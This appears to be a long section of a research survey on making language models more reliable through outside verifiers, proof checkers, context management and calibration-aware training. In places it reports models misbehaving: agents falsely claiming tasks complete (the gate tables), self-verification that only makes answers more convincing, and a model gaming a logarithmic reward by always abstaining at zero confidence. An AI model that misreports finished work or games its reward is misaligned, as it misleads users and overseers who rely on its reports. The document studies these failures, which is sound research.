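In most systems that report large gains, much of the gain comes from an outside check. A loop that checks and revises is only as reliable as the check that ends it, and the experiments on revision without feedback showed how poorly models can judge their own answers. Written proofs are a partial exception, because models have done surprisingly well at checking their own proofs in a fresh prompt.

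Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, define the loop as follows. A generator $G$ writes a first solution $y_0$ to a problem $x$. In round $r$, a verifier $V$ reads the latest solution and returns a verdict $v_r$ and written feedback $f_r$. If the verdict is a rejection, the generator writes a new solution with the old one and the feedback in view:

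$$(v_r, f_r) \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}), \qquad y_r \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}, f_r).$$

It stops as soon as the verifier accepts a solution, or when a set number of rounds has run out.

Suppose a share $a$ of the solutions are right, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and $e$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,e}.$$

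On a hard problem, the share of generated solutions that are right, $a$, might be 10%. Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its own right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, only 14% of the accepted solutions would be right. A test that accepts 90% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones would raise that figure to 91%. If the check never accepts a wrong solution ($e = 0$), every accepted solution is right, however unreliable the generator is.

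### From a second prompt to a proof checker

The more a verifier has in common with the generator, the more likely it is to share the generator's mistakes. The table lists kinds of verifier from least to most independent.

| Verifier | What it shares with the generator | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with a new prompt | All its knowledge and habits | Its own false beliefs |
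| Another model | Much of its training text | Mistakes common to both |
| A trained step-by-step grader | Often the model it started from | False premises behind valid steps |
| Executed code | Nothing, unless the model wrote the tests | Whatever the tests don't cover |
| A formal proof checker | Nothing, unless the model wrote the formal statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that a generator and a judge from the same model family may agree only because they share a mistake. One of their examples shows how the kinds of check differ. A model was asked for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder for 1024 as 29 instead of 1, made three more errors of the same kind, and answered 27 instead of 3.

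Comparing the answer with the written reasoning would not reveal the error, because 27 is consistent with the faulty steps. A step-by-step grader could stop the model at the first bad remainder. A one-line program would reject 27 without access to the reasoning, but it wouldn't show where to restart.

The survey also matches corrective actions to kinds of error. The system looks up evidence for an unsupported fact and recalculates a faulty step. If later steps used the faulty one, the system has to recheck those too, so correcting only the first remainder would not have corrected the answer. When the available evidence can't settle a claim, the remaining options are to ask for more information, abstain or refer the question to a person. Yu and colleagues found no single kind of detector that covers all of these cases.

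### Five Olympiad problems out of six

The best result for a model checking itself comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both generator and verifier, without web search, code or other tools:

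1. The model writes a solution. The prompt demands rigour and tells it to present partial results instead of guessing.
2. The model reviews and improves the solution.
3. With a grader's prompt, the model goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. The prompt forbids it to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
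5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one whose serious errors persist.

With each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. (The paper reports this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) In the baseline test, run by the evaluation project MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

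Huang and Yang don't report their total token use or spending, but their procedure takes at least seven calls, even when a solution passes every check. Gemini could use up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, or about 229,000 over seven calls, and it nearly always reached the limit on the first draft. Each failed check adds at least two more calls, and Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times. They first solved Problems 1 and 2 with hints, such as a suggestion to use induction. Solving them without hints took more computation.

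The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier, because the pipeline also gives the model more room to reason and revise. In the baseline, the model made many attempts and chose the best one itself, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gap. A run that repeated step 2 without the verifier would show how much the list of errors contributed. Part of the explanation may be that a flawed proof usually contains a specific step a reader can fault, while a wrong one-word answer doesn't.

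Huang and Yang also didn't measure how often the verifier was wrong, though in their experience it seldom missed critical errors. How much five checks help depends on why the verifier misses errors. Suppose again that 10% of solutions are right, and that one check accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. After a single check, 25% of the accepted solutions are right. If the verifier's mistakes are independent across checks, five checks raise this to 96%. But if the 30% contain flaws the model can never detect, five checks lower it to 18%, because they reject more right solutions and no more wrong ones.

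None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. Huang and Yang suggest having different models check each other's work. This might help even on problems that none of them can solve, since finding a flaw can be easier than finding a proof.

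### Training the verifier

Smaller models are much worse at checking themselves. When Wu and Raghunathan used an untrained Qwen3-8B as its own verifier, revision made the solutions more convincing to the model, so its scores rose from round to round, but accuracy stalled.

One remedy is a process reward model, which learns to score every step of a solution. It needs labels for the steps, which are expensive to get from people. Labels for final answers are cheap, but they don't show a verifier where the flaw is. Yu and colleagues note that automatic labels can inherit the bias of the model that produced them, and that process reward models may give low scores to valid but unfamiliar solutions.

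Self-trained verification, which Wu and Raghunathan published in May 2026, avoids the need for labelled steps. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can when it also sees a reference solution, because it only has to compare the two. The researchers therefore use two copies of the model. The teacher $V^\star$ sees the reference solution $y^\star$, and the student $V_\theta$ does not. Training minimises

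$$D\bigl(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}},$$

averaged over the generator's attempts $y$. The first term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to pull the student's feedback towards the teacher's. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Once trained, the verifier works without reference solutions.

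The researchers tested the loop on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts ("hard") or in none of 32 attempts ("hardest"). On the maths problems, it ran for up to 20 rounds.

| System | Hard maths | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 20.6% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 27.4% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
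| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 17.8% | 25.1% | 8.9% |

In science, nearly all of the gain came from training the verifier, since the untrained one produced almost none. The abstract's claim that the method roughly doubles accuracy on hard maths holds at most for the hardest problems, where accuracy reached 5.5%. On the other hard problems, the gain over an untrained verifier was about a third. The comparison with the larger model is also uneven, because it compares many rounds of writing and checking with a single attempt.

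Training the generator with the verifier's feedback also improved its first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan started from a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. After this training, it solved 47.7% of the hard maths problems on the first attempt without a verifier, up from 36.7%.

### Letting a step through only when conditions hold

Some tasks can be checked without a model. In HCRC, the wrapper described in *Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy*, a programming task comes with explicit conditions: a file exists, its code parses, it contains certain text, or a command runs successfully. The verification score is the share of these conditions that are met. The wrapper multiplies this score by the confidence score. If the result is below the threshold, it adds the failed conditions to the prompt and the model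 tries again, up to three times.

In the main tests the threshold was 1, so every condition had to hold. The wrapper computes the confidence score from earlier check results, and with the published settings a single fully successful check raises it to 1. The model's own confidence is not part of the score and therefore does not affect the gate at this threshold.

The fall in false completions from 4–7% to 0–3% comes from just three open models on small synthetic tasks. It amounts to a drop from five false completions to one in 85 tasks. The ten GPT and Claude models did much worse:

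| Model | Tasks | False completions without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 20% | 20% |

According to the paper, most of the remaining failures are tasks on which the model ran out of retries. The gate never certified these tasks, and counting only certified steps would give a failure rate of 0% by construction. In these cases, the gate replaced a false claim of success with an accurate report of failure, but the work still wasn't done.

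The remaining 20% may also be due more to the test than to the models. Four GPT models ended with the same false-completion rate and the same average of 97.5% of conditions met. If one of the eight conditions always failed in one of the five kinds of task, it would produce exactly those numbers. A faulty condition could cause that, although Llama 3.3 70B met every condition.

### A proof that nobody had read

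The strictest checks are in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note but no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

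Nobody could have refereed that proof by reading it, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

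Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the proof has taken longer, and Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft from 22 November, still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

Alpöge said he found the proof working with Claude. The certification covers only the result, not the search, so it isn't evidence that a loop of failed checks and retries produced the proof. It does show that people can rely on an argument that passes a strict checker without trusting, or even understanding, whatever produced it.

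A proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims, recommends running several tests before trusting AI-written code. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted from the guide, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem in that code. OpenAI had not claimed that they did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

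Mathematicians already use Lean to check their own work before releasing it. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster held back a result about fluid flow because its Lean check had not finished (reported by the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). These checks are also getting cheaper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

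### Questions without a cheap check

No program can decide whether a patient should have surgery or a city should raise its bus fares. Self-trained verification doesn't solve this problem, because it learns from reference solutions, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method extends beyond maths and science.

A program can still check parts of such questions. For the enoxaparin dose, it can multiply the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram and halt until a kidney result is on file, but it can't weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of another clot. For the bus fares, it can check the revenue figures against a source, but it can't decide how much a longer walk should count for an elderly passenger. When an answer passes these checks, its unchecked parts could look better supported than they are.

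The remaining check is usually a person. Yu and colleagues describe expert review as often slow and costly, and say its quality depends on how the system presents the evidence. They propose using fast signals to choose which cases get the stronger checks. In their illustration, a system answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. If experts spent ten minutes on each of the other 4,000 requests, they would need about 670 hours.

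### Does an outside check regulate reasoning?

A check that only accepts or rejects outputs regulates what leaves the system. Lean, for example, would accept the same proof whether the model reasoned carefully or found it by chance. A check that returns a diagnosis also influences the model's next attempt. This is control in Nelson and Narens's sense, with the monitoring done outside the model.

Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the feedback. On hard maths, feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 percentage points compared with telling the generator only that its solution appeared to be wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, found a similar effect when an answer key decided which answers to redo. GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% on nine sets of questions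 when it could consult a stronger model's notes on past mistakes, and 70.7% when it relied on its own reflections.

These loops still count as added control processes when the generator's weights stay frozen. But their success only indirectly supports the Epistemic Control Loop, which relies on the model's own signals to detect that reasoning has gone wrong. With a good verifier, the system needs those signals only to decide when a check is worth running. That decision matters far more when a check takes ten minutes of a doctor's time than when it takes a fraction of a second of computing.

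## Can a control process keep a model consistent over long conversations and tasks?

A control process can limit how much a model's early mistakes harm its later work. Restating the task and clearing old replies have both improved results, though neither restores the accuracy models reach when given the whole task at once. Making a model more consistent can also reduce its accuracy.

A model can be unstable in several ways. It may change its answer when someone rewords the question, contradict something it wrote earlier in the conversation, or build on an early error without contradicting anything. The last is the hardest to notice, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how it leads to results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

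### The compounding-error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argues that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

LeCun considers this compounding of errors unfixable without a major redesign. The same formula applies to the steps of a task. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If a control process catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and the model completes 500 steps 37% of the time, which is five times as many steps for the same chance of success.

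This calculation assumes that the checks never spoil a correct step. If the process also spoils 0.5% of correct steps, the effective error rate is about 0.7%, and only 3% of the 500-step tasks succeed. If it spoils more than about 0.8%, the model does better without it. In the revision experiments, several models spoiled 2.5% to 5% of their correct answers, so revising every step at those rates would be worse than not revising at all.

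The formula also assumes that errors are independent. LeCun himself has called this a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but half of the 500-step tasks succeed.

Errors do seem to cluster in practice. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make reversible edits to real documents and then undo them, for example by splitting a ledger by expense category and merging it back. After ten such round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content. Most of this came from a few round trips with losses of at least ten points each. GPT-5.4 lost that much in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant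 and the failures had been independent, 78% of runs would have had such a loss by the tenth round trip. Only 55% did, probably because some documents were much harder than others.

Finally, the formula treats every error as permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests testing it against a model that can recover. If a system goes off track with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, the share of time it spends on track settles at

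$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 4\%$, this is 80% for a task of any length. A strict checker such as Lean makes such recovery possible because the system can go back and try again whenever a step fails.

### How errors lead to more errors

Errors can also make later errors more likely, so the formula can overestimate how well a model will do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

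To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so their accuracy fell because of the errors rather than the length of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way models are trained, since a model trained to produce likely continuations tends to follow a series of mistakes with another.

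Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In LeCun's formula, this corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, so 1% is pessimistic for steps this simple.

The self-conditioning result is limited evidence about final answers because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still carry an early error to the end.

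### Giving a model the task in pieces

Conversations pose a difficulty that the running total doesn't, because users often leave out information and supply it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so the right answer is five hours.

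The researchers split about 600 instructions into pieces like these and tested 15 models on them. Average performance was 39% lower when a simulated user revealed one piece at a time than when the model got the original instruction. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the reworded pieces in a single message, although three smaller models kept only 86% to 92%. The models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers.

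The simulation probably understates the problem. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of the paper that it scores a model on its best attempt and ends as soon as an answer is right, so it can't detect when a model finds the right answer and later abandons it. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this kind of contradiction under the name self-coherence.

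Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a drop of 33% in a retest of those models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* that all five models they tested still lost accuracy, from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3 14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given the whole instruction at once, but it did not have the smallest loss.

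Systems can fail for different reasons. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. A controller could test for the first problem by rewording a question and treating a change in the answer as a warning.

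### Restating the task and clearing the conversation

A simple remedy is to repeat what the user has asked for. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four kinds of task:

| How the model got the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
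| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final message restated everything the model needed, but it recovered only about half of GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got the same pieces without the preceding conversation. Most of the remaining 14 points probably come from its own earlier replies, which were still in the context.

This suggests removing those replies. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers and made 14.7% of the right ones wrong. By the break-even rule for revision, these rates raise accuracy only if it starts below about 78%. Accuracy started at 69% and rose by nearly six points.

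The effect depended heavily on the task. Across all models, clearing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. Blanking a single reply improved the result in 64% of a selected group of failed conversations. However, the researchers found the helpful edits by trying each one and scoring the result, so a controller would need another way to choose which reply to blank. A reply's position poorly predicted whether removing it would help.

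Limiting the context has a similar effect. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.0 with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 47.8 with a limit of 10,000, and 76.1 when it got everything in one turn. A short context also helped in the running-total experiment, but the model needed only the latest total and the next word. In the dosing example, a short context might leave out the kidney result.

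### Errors that remain outside the conversation

Clearing the conversation can't remove an error that the model has already written into a file or database. In the document-editing experiment, every edit took place in a fresh session, so the models never saw their earlier replies. The errors accumulated anyway, because each session started with the damaged document.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how a system should record such errors. They stopped each agent (a model that acts through software tools) after it had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured how many of the next few entries, usually including the faulty one, were right at the end.

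This share rose from 51% with an uninformative note to 66% with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. Rewriting the history as though the agent had entered the correct value lowered it from 50% to 44%. Both edits contained the right value, but the rewritten history falsely showed it as already entered, which gave the model no reason to fix the grid. The edits also differed in position and apparent author, so the false claim may not explain the whole difference. Someone had to know the right answer to write the note, so the 15-point gain shows the effect of an accurate correction but doesn't establish what a controller could achieve by itself.

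These results favour keeping a record of the error and its correction. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the same trade-off in retries, where leaving a failed attempt in the context raises the error rate, but clearing it also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

### Storing commitments and checking against them

A control process can also keep its own record of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes LongHorizon-Harness, a system that stores the state of a task outside the model's context and updates it with facts verified in the environment. The paper reports gains on two computer-use benchmarks, but notes that errors can contaminate the stored state.

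Checking new conclusions against old ones is harder to get right. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each addition and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

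Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an epistemic memory that would compare conclusions without recalculating everything. When two conclusions conflict, at least one must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Preferring the older one is justified only if it is more likely to be right.

### Stability is not accuracy

Suppose a model reaches 100 conclusions early in a task, 70 of them right, and later reconsiders all of them with more information. It corrects 18 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the 70 right ones. A consistency check that blocks every reversal would prevent both kinds of change:

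| | Reversals allowed | Reversals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64 | 70 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 18 | 0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Same wrong conclusion both times | 12 | 30 |
| Stability | 76% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 70% |

The check makes the model perfectly stable but 12 points less accurate. The break-even rule for revision applies in reverse, so with the same rates, blocking would help if 95% of the early conclusions were right. Rosenbacke and colleagues would store only conclusions reached under low stress, which should make the stored conclusions more accurate, but confident errors would still be stored.

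A test that measures only stability would miss a loss of accuracy. Laban and colleagues define unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores when it repeats the same task. In conversations that revealed the task in pieces, the gap averaged about 50 points. But a model that fails every time has a gap of zero, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall.

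A more careful check would allow a reversal when new information justifies it. In the snowball conversation, the message about melting explains why three hours became five. If the answer changed without such a message, the controller could reasonably trigger a recheck. This distinction is less useful in long tasks, where almost every step brings new information and a model can find some reason for nearly any change. The controller would then have to judge whether the new information supports the new conclusion, which is another reasoning task it could get wrong.

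## Is training needed for a model to act on its own doubt?

Training isn't strictly needed, since even without special preparation GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was low. But training has done far more than prompting to make stated confidence informative, and much of reasoning models' ability to recover from a wrong step seems to come from it. Training makes checking and hedging habitual, but these habits depend on what was rewarded and weaken on unfamiliar kinds of question.

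### Why ordinary rewards encourage guessing

Reasoning models learn mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues made this argument about benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so a method that reduces guessing can seem to make a model worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered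 almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the prompt explained how the test scored errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

The argument explains missing abstentions better than it explains inflated confidence percentages. An ordinary reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it neither raises nor corrects it.

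### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added confidence to the reward. Their model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

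$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average at 60% confidence and 0.20 at 100%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

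A logarithmic penalty also makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, but it can make a bad answer the best choice. With the reward $c + c\ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)$, an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because the penalty outweighs the bonus for very small $p$.

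Damani and colleagues produced this collapse in a guessing game. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer −1 at 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but no right answers. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right. The prompt had offered −1 as a way to abstain, so the model didn't have to find that answer on its own. On HotpotQA, where nothing in the task suggested such an answer, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not collapse and scored 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the squared penalty.

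### What the reward changed

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning, including two ways of reading confidence from the model trained that way without retraining it. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the finished solution.

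| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
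| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. But the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better (0.72 against 0.69), and Platt scaling might well have corrected their calibration. The special training would therefore have been largely unnecessary for a controller that read those probabilities on familiar questions.

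The advantage of training appears on the other datasets, where the trained model's AUROC was 0.68 and no method of reading confidence from the ordinary model exceeded 0.60. Damani and colleagues suggest that the trained model may benefit from reasoning about its uncertainty, or from using the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. Its calibration error of 0.21 is still large, however. It could also be confident in several incompatible answers. When the researchers sampled different answers to the same question, its confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, as they should, but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

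Prompting alone helped much less than training. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The trained model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, and skipping it more than halved the length of the model's output.

Training on maths transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects. On maths itself, the trained model scored 0.67, below the separate classifier's 0.78. Damani and colleagues then tried first showing the model 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised its AUROC to 0.78 on maths and 0.66 on other subjects, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, a habit it had presumably picked up from maths. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not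 to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer then teaches it to be confident in that reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state one confidence in its answer, $c_a$, and another in its reasoning, $c_r$. They keep the squared reward for $c_a$ and subtract a further penalty:

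$$\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the strength of each penalty. The model loses reward if its two confidences differ after a right answer, or if it gave high confidence to its reasoning before a wrong one. Applying these penalties doesn't require anyone to grade the reasoning itself.

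Lee and Lee trained several models on maths and tested them on maths and on six other datasets. For Qwen3 8B, the results on the other datasets were:

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC also lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets to 0.16, from 0.20 with Damani and colleagues' reward, but the AUROC was 0.54 with both. Chance is 0.5, so a signal this weak would be of almost no use to a controller, even if it were well calibrated.

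The formula suggests one reason why calibration could improve without better ranking. Honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward. If both weights are positive, the best answer confidence is

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+\dfrac{\lambda_{\text{pos}}\lambda_{\text{neg}}\,p(1-p)}{\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,p+\lambda_{\text{neg}}(1-p)}},$$

which is below $p$ for any answer that isn't certain. With both weights at 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns most at a stated confidence of about 48%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a general push downwards will reduce their calibration error there without helping them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The improvement for Qwen3 8B can't be only this, since its AUROC rose as well.

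### Training a model to revise

A model can also learn to act on doubt by revising its answer. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, an early success in using reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself without outside feedback. A model rewarded only for a right second answer can learn to give its best answer first and hardly change it. SCoRe therefore begins by keeping first attempts close to the original model's while rewarding better second ones. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. On the MATH collection, revision lowered the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4 points.

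In SCoRe, the prompt for a second attempt still came from outside the model. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 check and backtrack within a single trace, although the reward for accuracy depends only on the final answer. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The models changed approach partway through only about 6.3% of traces, and these changes generally did not improve accuracy.

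### Why it can help to write a doubt down

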